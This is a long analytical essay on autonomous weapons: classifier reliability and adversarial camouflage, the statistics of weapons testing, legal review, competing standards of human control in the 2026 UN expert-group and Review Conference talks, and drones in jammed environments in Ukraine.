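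In war, some of the change is deliberate, because an enemy who can study a classifier, or one like it, can look for patterns that make it fail. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) describes patterns that cut a common detector's score from nearly perfect to well under half, on edited images in which the vehicles still looked natural. The patterns still worked when the researchers moved the vehicles to other backgrounds of the same type. The ICRC concludes that hacking, spoofing and other countermeasures make autonomous weapons inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime. Decoys and jamming also make many other weapons less reliable. But someone who knows how a missile homes in on its target can usually guess what sort of decoy will attract it, and it is much harder to guess what will mislead a classifier.

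All of the experiments above measure whether software finds an object or correctly identifies its type, and none counts strikes on things that the law protects. When camouflage hides a tank from a munition, the attacker loses an opportunity but breaks no rule. The experiments are good evidence that performance changes sharply with conditions. They are much weaker evidence of how often the change would put civilians in danger, which depends on where the developers set the threshold for a strike and what else is in the area.

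A weapon that keeps learning after activation can also reinforce its own mistakes. To learn in flight, it needs feedback on whether its classifications are right, and usually nobody is there to give it. One method is to treat high-scoring objects as confirmed examples. Suppose the weapon mistakes a lorry for a tank, with a score of 0.91. It then adjusts its parameters so that similar lorries score higher, and the next one gets 0.94. Each adjustment also leaves the weapon with a classifier that nobody has tested.

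A swarm can behave unexpectedly because of how its drones interact. If fifty drones each follow a sensible instruction to fly towards any place where another drone has reported a target, a single false report from a village could bring most of them there, and each could then make a further mistake. Testing the drones one at a time would not reveal this problem. It could also occur in drones that follow simple written rules, so it is a problem with swarms as much as with AI. Machine learning makes it worse because the drones may share one classifier, and something that misleads one of them may well mislead them all.

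Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that a criticism of one type of military AI often does not apply to another. The problems above support this. A single munition with a frozen classifier does not learn in flight or swarm, so it avoids the problems those features cause. But it is still opaque and vulnerable to unfamiliar conditions and deception, and only testing can show how serious these problems are.

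### How much a clean test record proves

Suppose testers present a weapon with 300 things it should not strike, such as civilian lorries, and it strikes none of them. The trials give some evidence that its error rate is low, but they do not show that it is close to zero.

If the true chance of a wrong strike is p and the trials are independent, the chance of getting through n trials without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The conventional 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of p at which this chance is 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which for large n is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. For 300 trials the bound is about 1%, so a weapon that wrongly strikes one lorry in every hundred would still pass all 300 trials about one time in twenty.

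If a weapon makes no wrong strikes in 30 trials with lorries, the upper bound on its rate of wrong strikes is about 10%. The bound falls to about 1% after 300 such trials and to one in a thousand after about 3,000. A single wrong strike in 300 trials raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%. Even a weapon with no wrong strikes in 300 trials could hit ten lorries if it met 1,000 in an afternoon. Trials against tanks do not lower the bound, because they measure how often the weapon finds its targets.

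The bound also applies only to the mixture of conditions in the trials. If the testers spread 300 trials evenly over 20 combinations of weather, light and terrain, each combination gets 15. Fifteen trials without an error in snow at dusk show only that the error rate in those conditions is below about 18%. Establishing the 1% bound separately for every combination of four types of weather, three times of day, five terrains and three levels of camouflage would take 54,000 trials, 300 for each of the 180 combinations. That total doesn't include tests of new tactics the enemy might use.

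The bound also depends on the trials being independent. Testers who fly the weapon 30 times past each of ten lorries record 300 trials, but if the weapon gives the same result every time it passes the same lorry, they have only ten independent trials and the bound is about 26%. Shaya similarly points out that images of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are near-duplicates, so dividing a collection at random puts almost the same picture in both the training set and the test set. The standard test on the civilian vehicles, on which the network scored 90.8%, divides its images this way.

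A ship's anti-missile gun needs far fewer trials than a classifier, although the formula is the same. The gun's engineers know the rule that triggers it, so they can calculate what it will do at untested speeds and heights, and use trials to check the calculation. Nobody has a theory that reliably connects a classifier's performance on bare soil with its performance in a wood. Its testers therefore have to rely almost entirely on trials, and they can learn little from them about conditions the trials didn't include.

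Self-driving car crashes show how much testers can fail to anticipate. *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (Cummings, 2026) sorts the cars' crashes in California in 2023 by cause. Half were rear-end collisions that Cummings, an engineering professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, attributes to possible false detections, in which the car brakes hard for an obstacle that does not exist. Another third followed unexpected actions by other people. Developers had not anticipated either category, though they had anticipated missed obstacles and bad plans, which together caused the remaining 17%.

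The cause of some rear-end crashes is uncertain, since people also drive into the back of cars that braked for good reason. Her broader finding, that the most common failures appeared only after the cars were on public roads, is harder to dismiss. She concludes that simulation alone is not enough and that states should build physical test ranges for military AI. She prefers this to banning AI in weapons, which she thinks is impractical because the same technology has so many civilian uses. But a test range will have no real civilians on it, so some failures may still appear first in combat, where, unlike on public roads, nobody may be recording them.

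### Legal review and updated software

Lawyers who review a new weapon have to judge whether its normal or expected use would be lawful. They can judge a rifle without knowing much about particular battlefields. But a weapon that uses a classifier may be accurate in one expected setting and very inaccurate in another, so the lawyers depend on testers to have sampled the right settings.

In the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer, writes that the tests must reproduce the type, source and quantity of data that the system will receive, and the tasks that people will give it. He says testers must list everything that could make the system go wrong, from hacking to corrupted software, and test each possibility. They must also check that the system reliably warns its operator when it is not working as designed.

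No tester can promise a complete list, as the self-driving cars show. The warning is difficult too, because a classifier may work as designed in unfamiliar conditions and still be wrong. A more realistic review would approve the weapon only for conditions the testers sampled well. It might, for example, permit version 4 of the software in open desert by day and forbid it near towns or in snow. Boothby thinks commanders may assume that a weapon their state issues is lawful within the limits that come with it. If so, every commander who relies on a badly drawn limit will make the same mistake.

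Boothby expects states to treat trust in AI as a matter of degree and to set thresholds for different uses in national policy. Conroy (2024), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a set of remarks for a Red Cross conference, is sceptical about measuring predictability in this way, because how much is enough probably depends on who is deciding and on the military aim. Calculating how many trials a threshold requires cannot settle this disagreement, but it can help a government estimate the cost of verification. A government that demands an error rate below one in a thousand cannot check that a weapon meets it unless it pays for thousands of trials in each setting.

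Software updates make a weapon's legal review harder to keep valid. Good trial results apply only to the version tested. If the manufacturer retrains the classifier because the enemy has started using new nets, its parameters change, and it may perform worse in cases unrelated to nets. The ICRC says that states must review a weapon again when a modification alters its function or effects, including changes that machine learning makes to how it selects targets. Boothby adds that a change in where or how a state intends to use the weapon calls for further legal advice even if the software stays the same.

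A full round of field trials for every update would be slow, and an army that freezes its software for a year may be sending out a worse weapon, since Stein and colleagues showed that retraining for camouflage can help considerably. Running each new version on sensor recordings from earlier trials is cheaper and catches many accidental changes. But if developers keep adjusting the software until it passes the same recordings, passing gradually stops being evidence that it will work on anything else. Reviewers would need to hold back some recordings that the developers have never seen, and add new ones from wherever the army now expects to fight. Frequent updates are a good reason for the "cradle to grave" testing that Davidovic and Regan (2023) ask for in *AI-Enabled Weapons and Just Preparation for War*.

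If a weapon keeps learning after activation, reviewers cannot examine the version that makes the decision to strike. At most, they could test the learning process by letting many copies learn in many settings and measuring how far their behavior drifts. Each copy's whole flight would then count as one trial. A whole swarm's flight would also count as one trial, so 300 trials of a fifty-drone swarm would require 15,000 drone flights.

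### Artillery is also known by probabilities

The ICRC says that the performance of complex swarms and weapons that learn "cannot be absolutely known", and that people can only describe it with probability distributions for the conditions they expect. The ICRC finds it hard to accept that a commander could reasonably anticipate the effects of such weapons.

As it stands, the argument that operators cannot foresee what a weapon will do if they know only probabilities would also apply to almost every weapon fired from a distance. A gunner's firing tables also give only probabilities, and armies have long treated these as enough foresight.

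A better version of the objection is about which probabilities the commander knows. Two imaginary weapons each meet 100 lorries a day and wrongly strike 2% of them on average. The first makes its mistakes independently, like a gun with ordinary scatter. It wrongly strikes about two lorries a day, and more than six on fewer than one day in a hundred. The second makes mistakes only when it snows, which is one day in 25, and on that day it wrongly strikes about 50.

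If the testers worked only in clear weather, the second weapon would have a perfect record and look safer than the first. Its errors are correlated, which means they tend to happen together because they share a cause. Human gun crews also make mistakes, but they do not all make the same one at the same time. The weapon's errors may happen across a whole army at once, since every munition with the same software has the same weakness.

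Correlation alone does not make errors unpredictable, however. A commander who knows about the snow can ground the second weapon that day and use it on the other days, when it is safer than the first. Artillery also has correlated errors. If a crew misjudges the wind, all its shells land off to the same side. Crews know this, and where they can, they watch the first shells fall and correct their aim.

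The main difference is that the classifier's errors are hard to bound. Gunners can calculate how far a wrong wind estimate will move a shell, so they can leave a margin around the village. Operators cannot leave a similar margin for the classifier's mistakes, because a lorry it mistakes for a tank may be anywhere in the search area. Nor can anyone list every condition that might mislead the classifier as the snow did.

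The ICRC's conclusion therefore holds for weapons whose error rates nobody has measured in conditions like those of the attack. It probably applies to most weapons that learn in flight, and to large swarms that have not been tested as swarms. It need not apply to a classifier that no longer learns once deployed, if the commander uses it only in conditions that its data cover well or where there are no protected people or objects for it to hit.

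### Whether test results can replace explanations

If a commander can know a weapon's error rates, an explanation of each output may add little. An army might have two munitions for the same task. One uses rules that anyone can read and mistakes one lorry in 50 for a tank. The other is opaque but, after very thorough testing in the same conditions, mistakes one in 1,000. The duty to choose means of attack that minimise civilian harm seems to favour the opaque one. It would be strange to choose the less accurate weapon, and risk killing more civilians, because its mistakes were easier to explain.

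Sullivan describes a widespread belief that the better an AI model performs, the harder it is to interpret, though he adds that opaque models may not always perform better. The Asser Institute's *Performance or explainability?* (2024) introduces work by Jonathan Kwik and Tom van Engers, who propose a general guideline, derived from existing IHL principles, for balancing performance against explainability.

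Governments have been moving away from requiring military AI to be explainable. According to Sullivan, NATO's first AI strategy made "Explainability and Traceability" a core principle, but the revised version recommitted to the principles without setting any goals for explainability. The US-led political declaration on military AI of November 2023 does not mention explainability. It calls for methods, data and documentation that people can inspect. In Sullivan's view, this covers what goes into a model but not the model itself.

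He thinks this is a mistake, because the law of targeting depends on reasons. A commander has to verify a target, which is hard without knowing what information led to the recommendation or how the system weighed it. His argument is persuasive for AI decision-support systems. An officer who learns that software flagged a building because of lorries parked outside can check whether the lorries are military. The argument is less persuasive for an autonomous weapon, because nobody is there to read an explanation between activation and the strike. The commander needs to know, at launch, how the weapon behaves in general.

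Boothby sees a harder problem with relying on tests alone, which is that a system may give right answers for the wrong reasons and later apply the same logic with disastrous results. One example is the radar network that could name military vehicles even after they had been blanked out. A legal reviewer who saw only its 99.1% test score would have had good reason to approve it.

But Shaya exposed the wrong reason by blanking out the vehicle and measuring accuracy again, a test that requires no insight into the network's internal numbers. Shaya cites researchers who had earlier used an explanation method that highlights the parts of an image that most influence a network. They found that their network relied on the background for six of the ten vehicles. Experiments like Shaya's measure how much that reliance matters. Explanations of this sort seem most useful to developers and reviewers for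 deciding which conditions to test next. They are a poor substitute for the tests because even a plausible explanation does not provide an error rate.

Boothby also asks whether it matters that people make mistakes too. He answers that people can find out why a person went wrong and learn from it, while with AI this may take too long or be impossible. That is a disadvantage when a new error appears during a war. Developers can sometimes correct a fault without fully explaining it, by collecting examples of the failure, retraining and testing again. Until they have done so, a commander who cannot find out why a munition hit a bus does not know which other buses are at risk, so the cautious response is to stop using that type of munition anywhere buses run.

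## What human control of an autonomous weapon consists of

Human control is a person's ability to determine and limit a weapon's effects, through limits set before launch or by intervening afterwards. Keeping a munition away from bus routes, for example, is a form of human control even if nobody touches the weapon after launch. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-made transcript of the debate, the ICRC told government experts in Geneva in early September 2026 that IHL requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. The ICRC said the law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself.

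### Control in design, at activation and in flight

Engineers exercise some control when they decide how far a munition can fly, how large its warhead is, what score its classifier must reach before a strike and whether it shuts itself down. These choices apply in every later attack without a commander having to remember them. But the engineers don't know where the weapon will be used or which civilians will be nearby, so they cannot judge any particular attack.

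When activating the weapon, the commander also limits the type of target, the area, the duration and the number of strikes. Suppose a reusable armed drone hunts tanks for two hours in an area that 60 civilian lorries enter every hour, and its classifier mistakes 2% of lorries for tanks. The commander should expect it to mistake two or three lorries for tanks. Halving both the time and the area reduces the expected number to about 0.6. But if snow has raised the error rate to 50%, the drone will mistake about 15 lorries even under the tighter limits.

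A limit of two strikes would allow at most two wrong strikes, whatever the classifier did. Apart from choosing an area with no lorries, it is the only one of these limits that still caps the harm when the commander badly misjudges the error rate. The limit has to cover the whole operation, because fifty drones with two strikes each could still hit a hundred lorries. A loitering munition that destroys itself when it strikes has a built-in limit of one strike.

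After activation, control depends on supervision by a person who can stop the weapon. According to the ICRC's 2019 paper on autonomy and robotics, the operator needs situational awareness (a sufficiently accurate picture of what is happening), enough time to intervene, and a way to do so, such as a radio link or a physical switch.

Each condition can fail while the others hold, and improving one does not fix another. The operator of a munition that is about to dive at an ambulance may have a working link and a full minute to intervene, but see only a box on the screen labelled "troop carrier", and so have no reason to stop the attack. With a better camera, the operator may see the red cross clearly, but only two seconds before impact. Or the operator may recognise the ambulance a minute before impact but be unable to stop the attack because the weapon has no abort function or jamming has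 cut the link.

The first two conditions become harder to meet as one operator supervises more weapons. An operator who watches 20 munitions can give each an average of three seconds of attention a minute.

The ICRC's 2019 paper calls supervision and the ability to intervene and deactivate "absolute minimum requirements", but says they are not a complete solution, for reasons including automation bias and the "moral buffer", the distance that a machine puts between people and the consequences of their decisions. The statement of September 2026 places less emphasis on live supervision. It still calls for users to be able to deactivate the weapon, but as one of several ways to control its effects.

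### Three standards and one salvo

Many governments started from the phrase "meaningful human control", which has no agreed definition. On a strict reading, someone must be able to follow what the weapon is doing and intervene for as long as it operates. Sri Lanka came close to this in September when it objected that "indirect" control would let machines attack without active supervision in real time. Jurist reports that the ICRC also still calls for "meaningful human control", but the ICRC means something looser by it. A government can therefore endorse the phrase without accepting any particular limit on its weapons.

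The standard of "context-appropriate human judgement and control" comes from the *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS). Under this standard, people must judge whether an attack will be lawful, and the controls they need vary with the circumstances. Belgium told the group that even "human judgment and control" was a compromise for states that had wanted "meaningful human control".

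In the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, updated in 2023, the United States asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase that does not mention control. Judgement exercised in design, testing and the decision to launch can count towards the appropriate level. At the group's March 2026 session, American delegates refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to Varella (2026) in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*. The report's publisher is a women's peace organisation that campaigns for a treaty.

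The standards diverge in a hypothetical case where twelve missiles fly towards a warship at 300 metres per second. The ship's radar detects them at 15 kilometres, and its defences must fire before they come within three kilometres, which leaves 40 seconds. An operator who needs ten seconds to check one radar track can check four of the twelve in that time. The captain has switched the system to automatic fire, limited it to fast, low objects in one sector and confirmed that no civilian flights are due there.

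The table applies the three standards to this case and two variations on it. No official body has ruled on these cases, so the entries are inferences from the wording of the standards.

| Case | Meaningful human control, read strictly | Judgement and control, as in the 2025 draft | Appropriate levels of human judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system fires at all twelve missiles and the operator can check four | Unacceptable for the other eight | Acceptable, because of the limits at activation | Acceptable |
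| A civilian jet strays into the sector and the system has no way to hold fire | Unacceptable | Probably unacceptable, because nobody can deactivate the system in time | Possible, if senior officials approved the system beforehand |
| The software lowers its own speed threshold during the attack, to include slower drones | Unacceptable | Unacceptable unless a person intervenes to approve the change | Acceptable if the commander intended it and tests covered it |

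Only the strict reading of human control rules out the ordinary case. This counts against that reading, because it would outlaw naval defences that have long been accepted. Singapore told the expert group that a person could not intervene meaningfully in an attack that lasts seconds, and gave air defence as its example.

The American entry for the stray jet reflects an exemption in the directive. Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. Supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases against saturation attacks are exempt, but a system that nobody can stop does not count as supervised, so it would lose the exemption.

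A hold-fire switch that stops the whole system would leave the ship open to twelve missiles, so the operator might still face a terrible choice. A control that exempts a single track would be far more useful. The operator of a gun with simple written rules would have the same 40 seconds, so machine learning does not cause this difficulty. But if a classifier picks the targets, the captain knows less about what else might trigger the system, and the operator has no time to make up for that.

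### Command as an alternative to control

Some military researchers think control is the wrong thing to ask for. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, argue that "meaningful human control" assumes machines with little autonomy and people who micromanage them. They start from the distinction between command and control in military doctrine. In Australian doctrine, command covers responsibility, authority, accountability, decisions and leadership, while control is a narrower authority over how others carry out orders.

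Many Western armies practise "mission command", in which a commander sets out the purpose of an operation, the result to achieve and the risk to accept, and subordinates decide how to carry it out. Hepworth and colleagues want to bring autonomous systems into this arrangement, so that a person commands them as part of a force rather than steering each action. Britain made a milder version of this point to the expert group, saying that states control their armed forces as well as their weapons, and that focusing on one person at one moment could miss this.

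The argument is right that people mostly control existing weapons before launch, but its comparison of a weapon to a subordinate is weak. A lieutenant ordered to clear a road of enemy vehicles is bound by the law of war and will probably hold fire when a school bus appears, even if the orders never mentioned buses. A munition on the same road would attack the bus if the bus matched its target profile. The expert group's 2025 draft says that IHL imposes obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines".

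Whoever commands a munition must therefore make in advance the judgements that a lieutenant would make on the spot, and turn an intention into a type of target, an area, a duration and a number of strikes. These are the same limits that are set at activation. Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge that several principles of mission command apply only partly to machines. "Disciplined initiative", the duty to depart from the plan when it no longer fits, is especially hard to transfer. A weapon that departed from its plan would be changing its own mission, which many governments want to prevent.

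### The expert group's draft

The 2025 draft would prohibit the use of a lethal autonomous weapon whose effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires. A weapon's effects can meet one of these conditions and fail the other. A commander might foresee that a swarm will spread into the next town but have no means of confining it. A mine's blast is limited, but nobody can anticipate whom it will hit.

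By September 2026 the main dispute was over what a person must be able to do after making the judgement. The chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, proposed that people may exercise control directly or indirectly, provided they determine from the anticipated effects that using the weapon will comply with the law. Pakistan objected that a state could satisfy this by making the determination in good faith, even if no one could restrain the weapon afterwards. It distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, an ability to act.

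Suppose a commander checks an area thoroughly and launches a munition that will circle over it for two hours. After half an hour, a column of refugees walks in. If nobody can recall the munition, the commander has taken care but lacks the capacity to respond to the change.

Ireland wanted people to remain able to act on their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore and Finland thought this implied constant control. Finland noted that every weapon has a point of no return, after which no person can call off the attack, but that an autonomous weapon's own software could still abort it at any stage. This could save lives if the attack is a mistake, but the software that has to detect the mistake may also have caused it.

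Norway read Ireland's proposal more narrowly, to mean that when the law requires a judgement, a person must be able to apply the result to the weapon at that moment. This reading seems closest to the duty in Article 57 to cancel or suspend an attack that proves unlawful. The case for a means of recall is much stronger for a weapon that operates for two hours than for a shell that is in the air for 40 seconds, because a commander may learn a great deal in two hours, while the shell's crew will rarely learn anything new before it lands.

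The United States accepted that long gaps between judgement and strike are a concern, and proposed measures to redirect, suspend or cancel an engagement, or otherwise intervene, "to the extent feasible". Its disagreement with Norway is therefore limited to weapons that fly for a long time and that nobody can feasibly recall. Under the American wording, an army might still use such a weapon for the full two hours, but under Norway's it would need a way to act on new information, or a mission short enough that no new information is likely to arrive.

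Another clause would prohibit a weapon from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". Of the draft's main requirements, this one addresses AI most directly. The reference to learning matters because a weapon set to attack tanks might learn in flight to classify some lorries as tanks. Without that reference, its owner could claim that the parameter, "tanks", had never changed.

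Delegations objected to the clause for different reasons in September. Israel wanted to forbid only changes that would violate IHL, so that software could adapt within legal and technical limits that people had set beforehand. This would allow useful updates, but nobody would check during the attack whether a change was lawful. Belgium wanted a stricter clause. The version then under discussion allowed "a human" to authorise changes, and Belgium noted that this could be an employee of the manufacturer, so it asked for a human operating the system. The United States found the clause problematic in practice and in law.

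The draft also requires that people can deactivate the weapon in a timely manner "and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself, so either capability would be enough. A timer that shuts a munition down after two hours needs no operator or radio link, but it would not protect an ambulance that arrives after one hour. The United States preferred wording based on an existing protocol about mines, under which users would neutralise a weapon, where feasible, once it no longer served its military purpose.

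Governments and the ICRC also disagreed about whether all of these measures are necessary for every autonomous weapon. The ICRC argued that they are, and observed that the measures are already general because they set no maximum area or duration. Australia said it could not support wording that required all of them in all circumstances, and Israel wanted to present them as examples. The United States considers three measures always necessary: a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the anticipated effects, and steps to limit civilian harm. It regards stopping a weapon in flight as sometimes infeasible.

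The draft lost its limit on the number of strikes during these talks. Denmark welcomed the deletion, while Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC wanted the limit back. Norway conceded that "scale of operation", which stayed in, also covers the number of strikes, but argued that making a weapon stop for fresh authorisation after a set number of engagements is a very practical safeguard. Norway has the better argument, because a classifier's error rate in the place of attack may be largely unknown.

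### How the limit to military objectives by nature disappeared

The December 2025 draft restricted autonomous weapons to "military objects" within a defined perimeter. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) treats this as a restriction to military objectives by nature and criticizes the July 2026 draft report for dropping it. The paper gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops temporarily and returns to civilian use before the strike. A tank cannot change status so easily, so a commander who limits the weapon to tanks has less to foresee.

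The restriction was most likely deleted because it would have created new law. Existing law lets armed forces attack a bus full of troops or a bridge on a supply route, if the attack meets the other rules. Israel, Australia and Türkiye insisted that the text should add no obligations to existing IHL, and a ban on using autonomous weapons against such targets would have added one. The ICRC acknowledged this when it grouped the restriction with a ban on weapons that target people and said that a treaty would need provisions that go beyond existing IHL. It asked for the restriction again during the September session, apparently without success.

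### What the group adopted in September 2026

The group adopted its final report by consensus at its 4 September session. In den Bosch later presented the report at preparatory talks for the treaty's Review Conference. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records him saying that it contains a description of lethal autonomous weapons, prohibitions and regulations based on IHL, a requirement for control and human judgement, and measures on risk and accountability.

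States negotiated even the order of the words in "control and human judgment". Israel supported this order because "human judgment and control" could suggest that people must control the weapon continuously. Pakistan disliked it because "control" without the word "human" might include a machine's control over itself.

According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the United States, Russia and others weakened the text by insisting on changes to widely supported provisions. The final version omits earlier references to design and development and to ethical considerations, as well as the words "predictability", "reliability", "explainability" and "traceability". According to the United Nations transcript, the chair acknowledged the day before adoption that some delegations did not see the terms in that paragraph as agreed under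 IHL or as having a shared meaning.

Dropping "explainability" probably adds little risk for civilians if the test data are good. Dropping "predictability" and "reliability" is more serious, because testers need those qualities to tell the commander anything useful. The chair's summary still includes a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances, which partly makes up for these omissions.

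The clause on mission parameters was still in the text on the last day. According to the United Nations transcript of 4 September, Türkiye said it understood the clause to permit autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within parameters that a person has already authorised. It added that the report creates no new legal obligations and does not require constant direct control. The report only recommended that the Review Conference endorse the elements and decide on future work.

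### The Review Conference of November 2026

A dispute over the rights of observers disrupted the conference's opening day, 16 November. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) attributes the delay to Russia. According to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), a clear majority then backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. The convention requires consensus, so majority support was not enough to adopt the proposal.

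Løvold, who favours a treaty, describes how the supporters made concessions during the last night. The "protocol" became "an instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", and Russia reportedly objected to both expressions. By half past three, the text said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions. The group will work on this instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding.

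Russia had argued at the preparatory talks in September that existing law fully covers weapons with AI, that nobody had made a convincing case for further restrictions, and that such weapons could reduce the harm done in war. It called human control important, but wanted each state to choose the form. The United States preferred voluntary norms, Jurist reports. It had earlier voted against a UN resolution on military AI, saying the resolution risked leading towards global governance of military AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

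Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a protocol. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one. The majority argued that the drafters of the existing rules did not have automated targeting in mind. Austria had warned in September that without common rules each government would interpret the law in its own way, and that another mandate only to discuss the subject would settle nothing.

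Both camps agree that existing law applies. The September debate supports Austria's point about interpretation, because governments that accept the same Article 57 could not agree on whether a commander must be able to recall a munition. A treaty could settle that question for the states that join it. But the convention's consensus rule gives Russia and the United States a veto over the treaty's content, and a treaty that other states write elsewhere will not bind either country unless it joins.

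## Control when communications are jammed or lost

An order to recall a munition usually travels by radio, so an enemy who jams the radio can end the commander's control in the middle of an attack. This happens constantly in Ukraine, where one of the most common weapons is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft that carries explosives. Its pilot steers it using live video from its camera. A jammer transmits strong radio noise on the drone's frequencies, and the pilot loses the video, the ability to send commands, or both. Distance, hills and buildings can have the same effect. A communications-denied setting is a place where jamming, distance or obstacles prevent the operator and weapon from exchanging signals.

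### How jamming leads to onboard guidance

*Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study by Kateryna Bondar for the Washington think tank CSIS, describes two kinds of Russian jammers. Portable jammers protect valuable equipment within a radius of 200 to 300 metres, and larger ones with powerful generators disrupt much wider areas. Ukrainian jammers also accidentally interfere with Ukrainian drones.

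A portable jammer cuts the link when the drone has almost reached its target. At 100 km/h, the drone crosses the last 300 metres in about 11 seconds. If nobody can steer the drone during that time, a lorry moving at 40 km/h will end up 120 metres from where the pilot last saw it.

Terminal guidance, which Ukrainian soldiers call last-mile navigation, lets a drone reach its target despite jamming. The pilot locks the drone on to a target from outside the jammer's range, and the drone steers itself the rest of the way. According to CSIS, the distance at which drones can recognise targets in combat has grown from 300 metres to about a kilometre. The longer range helps against jamming, but a pilot who locks on from a kilometre away has to decide 36 seconds before impact, when a vehicle looks ten times smaller than it would at 100 metres.

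Jammers cut off drones with and without AI. When an ordinary FPV drone loses contact with its operator, its attack usually fails, but a drone with AI terminal guidance continues its attack and the operator can no longer stop it.

### What the operator loses with the link

Suppose a pilot locks a drone on to what looks like an army lorry from a kilometre away, and a jammer then blocks all signals between the pilot and the drone. The pilot loses the closer view that might have shown that the lorry was a farmer's. If a school bus stops beside the lorry 20 seconds later, the pilot will not see it. A soldier watching through a second drone may see the bus and shout a warning, but the pilot can no longer steer the first drone away. Afterwards, the pilot will have no video from that drone showing what it hit or who was there.

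A jammer may block only the video or only the commands, because FPV drones commonly send video on one frequency and receive commands on another. If it blocks only the video, the pilot can still call off the attack when the observer reports the bus, but if it blocks only the commands, the pilot can see the bus arrive and has no way to call off the attack. An army that wants to keep some control should therefore protect the command signal first, provided someone else can see the target. Even a working link doesn't give instant control. CSIS reports delays of two to three seconds, in which a drone at 100 km/h flies 56 to 83 metres.

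Losing the record makes mistakes harder to discover. *Ukranian Drones*, a reposted article of uncertain origin, describes an attack with a Ukrainian drone called the Bumblebee. The pilot switched control to the drone's onboard AI. The drone lost its signal on the way down but kept going and exploded against the outside wall of a building. Another drone was filming, so the crew knew where the Bumblebee had hit, but it remained unclear whether the explosion had hurt any Russian soldiers.

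Investigators of the Zaporizhzhia strike could read the software in the wreckage because it was unencrypted. Ukrainian manufacturers encrypt their software to stop Russia from copying it, according to CSIS. The encryption would also leave outside investigators with much less evidence after a mistaken Ukrainian strike.

### What the ICRC asks for when nobody can intervene

The ICRC wrote in its 2019 paper on autonomy and robotics that people who supervise a remote system need a way to intervene, notably "a permanent communication link". It mentions direct physical controls as an alternative, but an operator several kilometres from a drone cannot reach them, so supervision ends when the link fails. For situations in which people cannot safely intervene, the ICRC recommends built-in fail-safes, though it warns that these can also be dangerous, for example when a self-driving car stops immediately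 on a busy highway.

The ICRC's later position paper says users must be able to monitor an autonomous weapon and deactivate it in time. Weapons that do not allow this "must be equipped with an effective self-destruction or self-neutralization mechanism". They also need a backup that stops them from working as autonomous weapons once they no longer serve the military purpose for which they were launched. The ICRC evidently does not regard every weapon without a communications link as unlawful.

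The requirement that users be able to intervene most obviously covers weapons designed without a communications link. If jamming disables a drone's abort button, its user cannot intervene either, so exempting the drone would make little sense.

The ICRC adds that a self-destruct mechanism does not by itself satisfy the duty to take precautions. Choosing an autonomous weapon also does not excuse an attacker from precautions that another available weapon would have made possible. In Ukraine such a weapon is sometimes available, because both armies also fly drones controlled through a trailing fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot affect. The cable limits the drone's range and can snag or break. But a commander who could reach a target near houses with one of these drones would find it hard to justify using a weapon that nobody could recall.

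Defense One's *Red Cross Calls for More Limits on Autonomous Weapons* cites General John Murray, who headed US Army Futures Command, as saying in January 2021 that people might be unable to supervise drone swarms where communications are heavily contested. That is the outlet's paraphrase. In the remarks it quotes directly, Murray was concerned about speed and doubted that any human could keep up with a swarm.

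### Three things a drone can do without a link

A lock-on drone finishes an attack on a target that a person has already picked, so it is not an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition. The Bumblebee was not one in that attack either, even though it flew the last part without human control.

A bounded-search drone looks for a target profile inside an area that someone set before launch. The Ukrainian firm ZIR Systems is working towards this. CSIS reports that the firm's system can operate without communications by following an uploaded mission to find and neutralise targets within a specified zone. Such a drone is an autonomous weapon even if its communications link works perfectly.

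A free-search drone starts its flight under a pilot's control. When the link drops, it searches wherever it is for anything that matches its target profile, and at that point it becomes an autonomous weapon.

If an attack starts at activation, as the ICRC holds, the enemy's jamming determines when a free-search drone's attack begins. The pilot might be flying the drone over a village towards a trench, intending to attack nothing in the village, when jamming triggers the search. Since jamming is normal in Ukraine, a commander could not treat this as unforeseeable and would have to judge before take-off whether a search from any point on the route would be lawful.

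In 2021, a UN panel of experts reported that forces in Libya had used drones, including the Turkish-made Kargu-2, that they had programmed to attack without a data connection to the operator. The panel called this "fire, forget and find". It did not establish that any of these drones had killed anyone while operating this way.

Programmers can reduce the risk that a lock-on drone loses its target and switches to another vehicle. For example, a lorry that is hidden behind a barn for three seconds while driving at 40 km/h should reappear within about 33 metres of where it disappeared. If the software accepts only a matching vehicle within that distance, it will rarely switch to the wrong vehicle.

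### How far a drone can get in twenty minutes

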